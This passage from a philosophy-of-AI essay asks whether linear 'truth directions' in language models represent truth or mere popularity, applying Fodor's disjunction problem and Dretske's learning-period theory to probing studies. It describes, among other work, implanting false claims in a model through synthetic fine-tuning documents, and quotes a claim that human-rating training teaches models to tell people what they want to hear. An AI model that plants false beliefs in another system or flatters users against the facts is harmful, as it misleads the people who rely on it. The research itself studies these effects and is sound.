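| widely believed | yes | no |
| true or widely believed | yes | yes |
| true and widely believed | no | no |

A direction that fired for both a popular falsehood and its negation would fail the coherence test, so coherence counts against the disjunction if the test set includes popular falsehoods. Actual directions are imperfect detectors, though, and some handle "not" badly for unrelated reasons.

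### Content, evidence and generalisation

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the difficulty with one in machine learning. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand, and it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. This is a failure to generalise, and more varied photographs may fix it. We can call the answer wrong because the people who built the classifier decided that the output "camel" should stand for camels.

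A truth probe's output also has a meaning of this kind, because researchers chose its labels, but the model's own state does not. This difference would matter even if we knew exactly how a direction generalises. If we had a complete list of the statements for which it would fire, in every context, the list might contain every true statement, every popular falsehood and nothing else. We could then say that the direction represents truth and is wrong about every popular falsehood, or equally that it represents "true or widely believed" and is never wrong. Further tests couldn't help us choose, because the list would already include their results.

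Asking what evidence supports assigning a content is different from asking what makes that content the correct one, a distinction Roche and Sober also draw. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about settled facts is about evidence, and better datasets would partly address it. Fodor's problem would remain even if we had all the evidence about firings we could want, because it is about what makes one description correct.

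### An invented example

Some invented figures show how much depends on what "correlates best" means. A researcher gives a model 1,000 statements and records how often a truth direction fires:

| Kind of statement | Number | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| true and widely believed | 400 | 380 |
| true, not widely believed | 100 | 70 |
| false, widely believed | 100 | 60 |
| false, not widely believed | 400 | 20 |

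The direction fires 530 times in all. Treated as a detector of truth, it is right about 450 true statements, for which it fires, and 420 false ones, for which it doesn't, so its accuracy is 87 per cent. The same calculation for the other contents, together with two conditional probabilities, gives:

| Candidate content | Accuracy | P(content given firing) | P(firing given content) |
|---|---|---|---|
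| true | 87% | 84.9% | 90% |
| widely believed | 85% | 83.0% | 88% |
| true or widely believed | 89% | 96.2% | 85% |
| true and widely believed | 83% | 71.7% | 95% |

Fodor's argument seems to rely on the middle column of percentages, and Roche and Sober read it this way in *Disjunction and Distality*. On that reading, premise 4 is hard to deny. "True or widely believed" holds whenever "true" holds, so its probability given a firing can't be lower, and it will be higher if the direction fires for even one popular falsehood. But the rule "choose the content that is most probable given a firing" leads beyond this disjunction to "true or false", which has a probability of 100 per cent and is uninformative.

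Dretske's definition of information avoids this empty result by requiring that the probability be below 1 before the signal arrives. It also requires a probability of 1 afterwards, which none of the four candidates reaches in the example, because the direction fires 20 times for statements that are neither true nor widely believed. Without those 20 firings, the probability would be 510/510 for the disjunction but only 450/510, or 88.2 per cent, for truth. Removing them would therefore make the direction more reliable, but on Dretske's definition its content would be the disjunction, not "true".

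We could instead choose the content that makes a firing most probable, which is the last column. The disjunction now comes last. If we divide the statements it covers into kinds that don't overlap, its firing rate is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. But the same arithmetic works against truth. The rate for all true statements is

(400 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.70) / 500 = 0.90

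which is lower than the 0.95 for those that are also widely believed. The rule therefore favours "true and widely believed", and all 70 firings for obscure truths become mistakes. Nor does it stop there. If the direction fires for every widely believed truth about French cities, "true, widely believed and about a French city" does better still. This rule makes contents too narrow, just as the other makes them too broad.

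Accuracy seems a sensible compromise because it counts both firings and failures to fire, so it needn't favour the broader content. "True" and "true or widely believed" differ only on popular falsehoods, so the disjunction is more accurate if the direction fires for more than half of them. If it fired for 40 of the 100 popular falsehoods instead of 60, "true" would be more accurate, by 89 per cent to 87, and those 40 firings could be errors.

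But if a theory chose between these two contents by accuracy, a direction could be wrong about some popular falsehoods only if it was right about most of them. Once it fired for more than half, its content would change and those firings would no longer count as mistakes. That would be strange, because a person who believes a popular falsehood is still wrong about it, however many others they believe.

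Accuracy also depends on which statements the researcher chooses. Suppose the dataset had contained 500 widely believed truths and 500 falsehoods that few people believe, with the same firing rates of 95 and 5 per cent. All four contents would have scored 95 per cent. Yet the direction would have been the same, and presumably it would have represented the same thing.

The firing rates within each kind of statement don't depend on this choice. Among widely believed statements, the direction fires for 95 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Among the rest, it fires for 70 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. Being true and being widely believed are therefore each associated with firing when the other is held fixed. If the rate for widely believed false statements had also been 5 per cent, there would have been little reason to consider "true or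 widely believed".

None of this determines whether the 60 firings for popular falsehoods are mistakes. People who disagree about that can agree about every number in the tables. To settle it, a theory needs another fact about the direction, such as how it came to fire for true statements, what the model uses it for, or whether it would still fire for popular falsehoods if it had never fired for truths.

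## What experiments show about popular falsehoods and obscure truths

Fodor's argument works only if a truth direction fires for at least some popular falsehoods, and the rates given so far for how often it does are invented. No published study appears to have measured these rates for both popular falsehoods and obscure truths while checking how many people believe each statement, so the evidence has to come from studies designed for other purposes.

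Most of these studies report an AUROC, which depends on how a probe ranks statements and not on its threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still fire on few true statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models, using 200 new statements. The median AUROC was 0.96. But when the threshold let through only 1 per cent of false statements, the direction fired for half of the true ones in the median model. Letting through 5 per cent of the false ones raised this to 76 per cent. A direction's failure to fire on an obscure truth about Kirkby Underwood is therefore little evidence of a problem with obscure truths until we know how often it also fails on well-known truths about Paris.

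### Truth and probable text

Language models learn to predict text, so a direction that appears to represent truth may instead represent how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this possibility in 2023 on LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. Their main datasets contained 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, 354 Spanish–English translations, and 1,980 comparisons of each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". As a control, they collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B.

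A probe trained on the control dataset learns to tell probable endings from improbable ones. It generally did badly on the factual datasets, especially where probability and truth diverge. For example, LLaMA-13B's most probable continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia". The model also gives a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

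Probes trained on factual statements transferred much better. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were at least 92 per cent accurate on Spanish translations, which is hard to explain if they had learned something about the size of numbers. One failure was that the direction for "larger than" pointed almost exactly opposite to the one for "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that each dataset contains some other property that correlates with truth in that dataset but with falsehood in others, so they recommend training on statements together with their opposites.

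They also intervened on the model's answers. They gave it a list of statements, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and left the last label for it to fill in. While it processed the last statement, they added the truth direction to some of its activations in layers 7 to 13. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The size of the effect is

E = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

where D⁺ and D⁻ are the averages for true and false statements without any intervention, and D* is the average for false statements with it. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. A corresponding formula covers subtracting the direction from true statements. For LLaMA-13B, with directions found by the difference of means, the results were:

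| Direction found on | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|
| cities and their negations | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| cities only | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| probable and improbable text | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The most effective subtraction took the model from answering TRUE with an average probability of 77 per cent to answering FALSE with 92 per cent.

Marks and Tegmark stress that the control direction had a much smaller effect than the others. But in the first column it is not far behind the direction from cities alone, and in LLaMA-2-13B the gap was even narrower, with 0.68 for the control and 0.77 for cities. Logistic regression on the same control text gave almost no effect (0.01), so the effect depends heavily on the method. The experiments make it unlikely that a truth direction only measures how probable text is, but the direction may not be wholly independent of that probability.

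Probably few people have ever written that eighty-one is larger than sixty-four, but everyone who considers it would agree. The comparisons therefore count against "often asserted in the training text" as the content of the direction, at least if that means the exact sentence, but they don't count against "widely believed".

### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions are popular falsehoods, and the corresponding truths are often obscure. Researchers mostly take examples from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models tended to do worse. *HalluLens* (2025) links this to models imitating falsehoods that appear frequently in their training data.

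Those scores come from older models and measure only their answers, not their activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer (he sang in a band called The Police). The study found that a probe of a model's activations can sometimes recover the truth when the model's output is wrong. We therefore can't infer from a model's false answers that its truth direction responds to the same falsehoods.

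A better test is to fit a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to misconceptions. If every falsehood in the test set is widely believed and none of the truths is, a perfect detector of truth would have an AUROC of 1. A perfect detector of wide belief would have an AUROC of 0, because it would rank every falsehood above every truth. A detector of "true or widely believed" would respond equally to all the statements and have an AUROC of 0.5.

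*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports a test of roughly this kind, using Azaria and Mitchell's classifier trained on their simple statements. The test sentences were derived from TruthfulQA using two language models, 842 with Llama 2-7b and 331 with OPT-6.7b, and about half of each set were true. The classifier generalised poorly, which we would expect if it had learned to detect "true or widely believed", but also if it transferred badly in general. The researchers concluded that it also generalised poorly to model-generated statements in general, so misconceptions may not have been the problem.

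Other work fits the direction on the misconceptions themselves. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained linear probes on intentionally misleading questions and answers, and found that moving a model's activations along the resulting directions made its answers more truthful.

This shows that models carry information that separates misconceptions from the corresponding truths, but not that this information is about truth. If every falsehood in the training set is popular and no truth is, a direction that represented "not what people usually say" would separate them perfectly, and pushing a model along it would improve its answers to the same questions. Training only on misconceptions reverses the usual correlation between truth and popularity, but distinguishing the two requires training data in which they are uncorrelated.

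Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared several kinds of material in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The statements came in pairs that differed in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini took the direction along which the activations in a pair differed most, and set it beside a probe trained by logistic regression. Both faced pairs left out of the fitting, and the AUROCs were:

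| Statements | Direction of greatest difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA together | 0.638 | 0.841 |

CounterFact is a collection of factual claims, many of them obscure. On TruthfulQA alone the direction of greatest difference scored 0.656.

Vicidomini says the score on the mixture is low because the truth direction varies with the subject. Each category of fact has its own direction, and a direction fitted to several categories is a compromise. The angles between these directions follow a similar pattern in all 14 models studied, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement error. Vicidomini also argues that a full probe does better on the mixture because it can combine several directions. But the weights of a linear probe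 also define a single direction, so the score of 0.841 shows that one direction can rank the mixed statements fairly well, and that it isn't the direction along which they differ most.

Popularity would also explain the result. In CounterFact, the true statement of a pair is normally the better-known one, while in TruthfulQA it is often the less popular one. A popularity direction would have to point opposite ways for the two sets, so fitting it to both would cancel much of it out. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could fit the direction on CounterFact alone and apply it to TruthfulQA. The AUROC should stay above 0.5 if the direction stands for truth and fall below 0.5 if it stands for popularity.

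### Beliefs of another era

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closest to varying belief while holding truth fixed. It covers 15 historical characters, ten of them real people, such as Darwin, and five of them types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and used it to score these falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B.

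Before any role-play, the two kinds of falsehood received nearly the same average scores in the study, −1.10 for those the characters would have accepted and −0.97 for those they would have rejected. Statements that are true now and that the characters would have accepted averaged +0.41. If belief in the character's time had made the probe more likely to fire, the accepted falsehoods should have scored higher than the rejected ones, but they scored slightly lower.

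The model does represent what such people believed. A second probe, trained to tell the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones, was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (the cosine of the angle between them was −0.003). The truth direction is therefore largely insensitive to the information about belief. This is probably the best evidence so far against the idea that a truth direction is just a belief direction.

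The luminiferous aether example is evidence about past belief, however. Modern writers mention the aether mainly to say that physicists abandoned it. The claim that it exists is false and hardly anyone now believes it, so a direction that represented "widely believed today" would fail to activate on it, just as a truth direction would. The claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains is different, because many writers still assert it.

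After the researchers fine-tuned the model to play the characters, the falsehoods that the characters would have accepted scored 0.43 on a scale where the average ordinary falsehood scores 0 and the average ordinary truth scores 1. Fine-tuning had raised their score by only 0.05, so they had started at about 0.38, already well above an ordinary falsehood. The falsehoods that the characters would have rejected had similar scores, which suggests that the subject matter or plausible wording raised the scores, rather than anyone's belief.

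The study also included truths that the characters would have rejected. For example, someone who lived before the 1850s would have rejected the germ theory of disease, though it isn't an obscure truth today. In the model's normal state, these truths scored 0.24 lower than truths the characters would have accepted, but the difference went in that direction for only 9 of the 15 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The scores come from layer 30, and when the researchers tested their probe on statements in the chat format, it ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of this model.

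### Claims planted in the training text

In *Believe It or Not*, researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 documents such as news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

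They then trained a truth probe on unrelated general knowledge, using activations from layer 35, and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implanted claim as believed only if the probe classified it as true and the correct claim it replaced as false. Most of the claims met this criterion at a high rate. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

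So a truth direction can come to fire for a falsehood because documents assert it. The correct temperature for a cake and the number of people who knew it stayed the same throughout the experiment. The direction's firing for the 450°F claim is therefore a mistake whether the direction stands for "true" or for "widely believed", because the claim is false and hardly anybody believes it. The firing would be correct only if the direction had a content such as "often asserted in the training text". The experiment is a good model of how a popular falsehood might get into a language model, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents truth or popularity.

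How often a claim is asserted may not fully explain the results either. The inverse cube law had as many supporting documents as the claims about cakes did. But the original training text must contain many statements of the inverse square law, so the blatant falsehoods may have failed because more text contradicted them than supported them.

The researchers also tested whether any direction could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They then trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before then.

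This suggests that the standard truth direction and the one found by the stricter search respond differently to many of the same claims. That does not make the stricter one a purer measure of truth. When the researchers broke one of these probes down into simpler components, they found some that corresponded to truth and falsehood, a group that responded to hypothetical scenarios, and another that responded to "normalness", meaning text that is statistically typical or culturally conservative. They suspect the probe was relying on a quirk of the generated documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A component for normalness is also worryingly similar to one for "widely believed".

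A direction's response to a claim can change even when the model is not trained on new documents about that claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. False statements that denied historical atrocities, or praised those responsible, moved 0.28 of the way from the average falsehood towards the average truth. These statements had not become truer or more popular, and the medical advice presumably didn't assert them. This spillover would make sense if models learn to separate true from false partly because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

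### Obscure truths

Obscure truths are hard to use as tests because the model may not have learned them. If it has learned nothing about Kirkby Underwood, a direction that represents truth will classify statements about the village's location no more accurately than one that represents popularity.

Such gaps in knowledge are common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B had answered wrongly with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and measured where the correct answer ranked among possible next tokens. On questions about obscure entities, its median rank was 42nd in Mistral-7B and 16th in Qwen-8B, and over 34 per cent of correct answers fell outside the top 100. On questions about well-known entities, less than 8.3 per cent did. This is evidence about outputs, but it shows how little information some models have about obscure subjects.

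Vicidomini tested both a model's factual recall and its truth direction. Given the beginnings of 200 statements from CounterFact, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 64 (32 per cent) correctly. On pairs from the same collection, its truth direction had an AUROC of 0.792. At first sight, the direction seems to carry information about facts that the model cannot produce.

A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Imagine that the direction separates true from false perfectly for the 32 per cent of facts that the model can produce, and is useless for the other 68 per cent, whose true and false versions all get middling scores. If we pick a true and a false statement at random, the direction can go wrong only when both concern facts that the model can't produce, and then it goes wrong half the time. Its AUROC would be

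1 − 0.68² / 2 ≈ 0.77

This is close to the 0.792 that Vicidomini observed, so the direction could be almost useless for facts the model can't complete. The overall score doesn't prove this, however. As Vicidomini points out, the test of knowledge gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, since a model may know a fact but continue the sentence differently. The direction is also imperfect even on common facts, so it probably picks up something about the rest. Settling the matter would take separate scores for the facts the model completed and those it didn't.

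Across the five Qwen models in the study, the truth direction's AUROC rose with the model's knowledge, from 0.705 in the model that completed 28 per cent of the statements to 0.844 in the one that completed 40 per cent. Of the two Gemma models, however, the slightly less knowledgeable one scored higher. In Llama-3.2-3B, the whole activation gave an AUROC of 0.787 at the layer where truth was easiest to read, but the part of it that came from attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, gave 0.887. A weak signal in the whole activation therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

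For the disjunction problem, we would also need to know how often a direction fires, which AUROC doesn't measure. If a direction can't separate true from false statements about obscure villages, its AUROC would be 0.5 whether it fires for all of them, none of them, or some at random. Only firing for none of them would suggest that the direction stands for something like "widely believed". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* offers one way to distinguish these cases, by adding a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false".

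Suitable statements now exist in large numbers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds a dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 37 relations and one sentence template for each. Every subject appears once with its true object and once with a false one, as in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". Each false object is the true object of some other subject, so the object alone doesn't reveal whether a statement is true. The dataset draws subjects from ten bands of fame to keep famous ones from filling the sample. However, a subject's fame doesn't measure how many people believe a given statement about it, since many people could name a film star without having any opinion about the star's military service.

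### The four cells

Of the four kinds of statement in the earlier invented example, researchers have measured two many times and the other two only in part:

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Measured in almost every probing study, usually with statements about cities and other simple facts | CounterFact contains obscure facts, but the scores mix them with better-known ones, and no survey shows who believes them |
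| **False** | Probes have been tried on TruthfulQA, but without firing rates for falsehoods of known popularity | Measured in almost every probing study; the discarded beliefs of earlier eras mostly belong here too |

A study that filled all four would first have to find out what people believe. Appearing in a list of misconceptions doesn't show that a falsehood is popular, since people answered 94 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully. The researchers could show each statement to a few hundred people and ask them to answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The share who answer "true" would measure how widely people believe the statement, and a high share of "don't know" answers would identify it as obscure.

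The statements should have the same form in every cell, so that a probe can't tell the cells apart by their wording. Capital cities would do:

- The capital of France is Paris. (true, widely believed)
- The capital of Australia is Sydney. (false, and a common mistake)
- The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud. (true, obscure)
- The capital of Palau is Funafuti. (false, and believed by almost no one)

Many other misconceptions are hard to fit into such a scheme because people usually correct them with a negation. For example, the instructions for generating statements in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which aims to remove surface clues from truthfulness tests, warn against using "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" as a false statement containing a negation, because the sentence is true. If most of the truths in a dataset contain "not" and most of the myths don't, a probe can do well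 by detecting "not".

The researchers would then fit a truth direction in the usual way, on familiar truths and unpopular falsehoods about other subjects. They would also have to fix a threshold before looking at the results for popular falsehoods and obscure truths. Fitting the direction may not settle the threshold, since Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine the best one. One option is to set the threshold so that the direction fires for 5 per cent of a separate set of unpopular falsehoods, and to report how often it then fires for familiar truths as a baseline.

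Popular falsehoods and obscure truths can show whether a direction tracks truth or popularity only if the model has learned the correct answers. If the model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, a direction will fire for that claim whether it represents truth or popularity. If the model has never learned that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, neither kind of direction can be expected to fire for that claim. In a model that has learned both capitals correctly, a direction that tracks truth should fire for the Ngerulmud claim but not the Sydney claim, one that tracks popularity should fire only for the Sydney claim, and one that tracks "true or widely believed" should fire for both.

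Asking the model directly might not show what it knows, because it may have learned to recite the correction without using it. *Believe It or Not* therefore set tasks in which the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing the code for a smart oven. Similarly, one could ask the model to plan a visit to the Australian parliament.

Popularity and frequency in print also need separating. A myth may be widely believed although most of the pages that mention it are debunking it. For a model whose training text is public, the researchers could count the passages that assert each statement and fit an equation such as

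s = a + bT + cB + d log(1 + N)

where s is the statement's score along the truth direction, T is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, B is the share of people who believe it, and N is the number of passages that assert it. The coefficients b, c and d then estimate how much each property adds when the other two stay the same. If the direction tracked truth alone, c and d would be close to zero for statements about which the model is well informed.

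Each cell would need several hundred statements. If a direction fires for 60 out of 100 popular falsehoods, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points. At the same rate with 400 statements, it is about 5. Obscure truths are easy to find in those numbers, but the scarcity of falsehoods that surveys have shown to be popular would probably limit the size of the study.

An experiment with planted documents could get around that shortage. One group would assert, as before, that cakes bake at 450°F. A second group would report that most people believe this and that they are wrong. Researchers would train one copy of the same model on each group and compare the claim's scores. If the score rose only in the first copy, the direction would be responding to assertion. If the score rose in the second copy as well, the direction would be responding to reports of popularity even when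 the same documents deny the claim. Repetition of the words alone might also raise the score, so the researchers should train a third copy on documents that call the claim false and don't mention who believes it.

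## Dretske's learning period compared with the training of a language model

Even complete results from such studies would not show which firings were mistakes. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state's history determines this, because the state acquires its content during a period of learning.

### The 1981 proposal

Suppose a teacher wants a child to recognise dogs.

1. The teacher shows the child dogs and other animals, always at close range and in good light, and corrects the child's wrong answers.
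2. A state of the child's brain comes to occur only when the animal is a dog, so it carries the information that the animal is a dog.
3. The lessons end. The state now has the content "dog", because that is the information it carried by the end of them.
4. Later, a fox in poor light produces the same state. The state can't carry the information that the animal is a dog, since it is a fox. But the state still has the content "dog", so it is mistaken.

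Goldstein and Levinstein condense this into the condition that a state represents that p if and only if it carries the information that p at the end of its learning period. The child's early mistakes therefore don't affect what the state represents. Each state has its own learning period, so a child may finish learning about dogs before starting to learn about rust.

### Fodor's objections and some replies

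Fodor objected in 1984 that nothing marks the end of learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for years before they settle on the correct use, if they ever do. If learning has no clear end, we can't tell whether a state that a fox causes is a mistake or part of the process that fixes the state's content.

One could reply that the end of the learning period may be vague, like the end of childhood, as long as there are clear cases on either side. But Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, argues that a concept's meaning can change gradually. Someone might form a concept on first seeing a caiman and then apply it to crocodiles for the rest of their life, and it is implausible that they would be wrong about crocodiles all that time. If repeated use can change a concept's content, a person who regularly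 took foxes for dogs would slowly come to represent "dog or fox", and the mistakes would turn into correct representations.

Fodor also asked what would have happened if a fox had appeared during the lessons. If seeing a distant fox produces the state in the child a minute after the last lesson, the same fox would have produced it a minute before the lesson ended. So we could equally say that the child learned to represent "dog or fox" and that no fox appeared during the lessons. Dretske can't easily dismiss a merely possible fox, because he also counts merely possible causes in his example of water and XYZ.

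Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible under the laws of nature. If a law guarantees during the lessons that a dog is present whenever the child's state occurs, the same law should hold afterwards, and the child could never be wrong. Dretske could answer that the guarantee holds only at close range and in good light, and that these conditions lapse when the lessons end. Fodor's rejoinder is that if the state indicates a dog in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light, Dretske must justify carrying the good-light content over into bad light.

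The philosopher Jesse Prinz adapted Dretske's idea in a way that would exclude the merely possible fox. On his account, a concept represents Xs if it varies with Xs in a lawlike way and an X was its "incipient cause", the thing that first gave rise to it. The fox is excluded because a dog actually came first, even though a fox could have. Artiga objects that nothing ensures the first cause was a real example and not a lookalike. Truth directions raise a further problem, because most true statements in a training text are also widely believed, whereas no dog is a fox. The statement that first activated the direction was probably both true and widely believed, so we can't use the first cause to tell which of the two properties the direction stands for.

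Fodor's last objection is that a naturalistic theory can't say the child learned "dog" because the teacher meant to teach it. The teacher's intention is itself a thought with a content, and such a theory may not use one content to explain another.

A defender could describe the teacher's effect without mentioning intentions. If the fox had appeared during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected the child, and the correction would have changed the child's brain whatever the teacher had in mind. This also gives a partial answer to the question about the fox, which would have produced the state once but might not have gone on producing it. The answer is only partial because a teacher whom the fox also fooled would have corrected nothing. For a language model, then, we need to know which errors its training corrects. (Dretske's own theory of 1988 relies less on lessons and more on the job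 that a state acquires.)

### Pretraining

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is the obvious candidate for a learning period. If a passage begins "People use only ten per cent of their" and continues "brains", training adjusts the weights to make "brains" more probable. The adjustment is the same whether or not the claim is true. Training corrects departures from the text, so it reinforces popular falsehoods that the text asserts instead of correcting them.

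Dretske's condition requires that by the end of the learning period a model's truth direction fires only for truths. A model trained on text with many falsehoods might still meet this condition, but not if the direction fires for even a few of them.

Suppose that at the end of pretraining the direction fires for 100 statements in a test set, of which 80 are true and widely believed, 15 are obscure truths and 5 are popular falsehoods. When the direction fires, the probability that the statement is true is 95 per cent, and the probability that it is widely believed is 85 per cent. Of the three candidate contents, only the disjunction "true or widely believed" therefore meets Dretske's strict definition. With that content, the direction is correct when it later fires for the claim about the brain. The result would be the same if only 5 in a million firings were for popular falsehoods.

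If Dretske required a probability of only 0.9, "true" would qualify at 0.95, and the firings for popular falsehoods could be mistakes. But he identifies a state's content with the most specific information it carries, and a threshold below 1 leaves no single most specific candidate. Suppose 2 of the 95 true statements are about France. "True and not about France" then has a probability of 0.93, so it also qualifies and is more specific than "true". We could keep excluding subjects until only 90 statements were left, and different exclusions would give different contents.

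We also can't find a cleaner stretch of pretraining by looking earlier. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers publish their training data and many intermediate versions. These models receive their text in random order during the main phase of pretraining, so popular falsehoods should be about as common in the first billion tokens as in the last.

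### Post-training on human ratings

Many developers then train the model on ratings of its responses. Unlike a passage of text, a rater can reject a fluent falsehood. For example, someone who knows a little neuroscience will mark down an answer that repeats the claim about the brain.

However, a rater who believes the claim may mark the same answer up. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the first phase of training teaches a model to predict text and the second teaches it "to tell people what they want to hear". Ordinary raters are less likely to catch popular falsehoods than other errors, because so many raters believe them. Expert raters with time to check each claim would do better, and with enough of them the second phase might resemble Dretske's lessons.

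Even then, the ratings would come after pretraining. Models that have had only pretraining already have truth directions, so ratings could at most revise a content that the direction already had. Ratings also act on the direction indirectly, because raters judge what the model writes, and they judge its general quality as well as its truth. A model could learn to keep the claim about the brain out of its answers while its truth direction still activated for that claim.

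### Training the probe

Training a probe looks more like Dretske's learning period than either of the other candidates does. A researcher picks clear examples, corrects the probe's answers during training, and afterwards counts its disagreements with the facts as errors.

Training a probe changes only the probe and leaves the model's activations as they were. Similarly, a biologist who learns which of a monkey's calls goes with eagles has been through a learning period, but her learning doesn't change what the call means.

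One could treat the model and the probe as a single system that has learned from the labels. Fodor's question about the fox then applies to that system. Researchers usually train probes on uncontroversial statements. If they had added a popular falsehood just before the end of training, the probe might well have classified it as true. The label would have marked that answer as wrong, but one correction among a thousand examples would hardly have changed the probe.

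### When truth directions form

If pretraining is the learning period, it should matter when in pretraining a truth direction appears. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in very small transformers, the same general type of network as large language models, trained on an artificial language. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, analogous to "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

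A model that notices whether the first attribute is correct can predict the last one better. If the first is wrong, the last will be random too, and the model should spread its bets. When there are very many possible attributes, noticing this reduces the model's average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct, about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are, and zero when all are.

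With ρ at 0.99 and 512 subjects, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident about the last attribute in false examples. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order of events when they trained small transformers on real sentences from CounterFact.

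Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the separation but did not prevent it. With ρ at 1, the model never developed a truth direction. A simplified version did develop one from true examples alone, because its design gave equal weight to every earlier token. When training could adjust those weights, the model learned to ignore the first pair, which did not help predict the last attribute.

A truth direction may therefore form only if the training text contains falsehoods, and perhaps only if those falsehoods occur together. As evidence that they do, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event marked certainly false is normally one that the article reports as not having happened. An accurate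 report that a meeting did not take place isn't a falsehood, so the result is weak evidence that false assertions cluster in ordinary text.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave each version groups of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false. They measured how often the model could complete the final fact, and how well a linear probe could classify the earlier statements as true or false from the model's activations.

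| Training step | Final fact completed | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.831 |

In Pythia, the two abilities grow together, without the long delay seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary training text keeps introducing new facts. On this evidence, the learning period for Pythia's truth direction would last for nearly all of pretraining, and popular falsehoods would be present throughout.

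The results also do not settle what the direction had come to represent. In the artificial language, "true" means that the attribute is the most frequent one for its subject. In the simplified model, the direction depends on whether an attribute matches the one the model has memorised. If ordinary models work similarly, and most passages about the brain assert the ten per cent figure, the model will memorise that figure and the direction will fire for it from the time the direction forms.

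### When the learning ends

The weights of a released model normally stay fixed while people use it, and nothing in a child's life corresponds to this. Any firing after the weights are fixed would belong to use rather than learning, which weakens Fodor's complaint that learning has no end.

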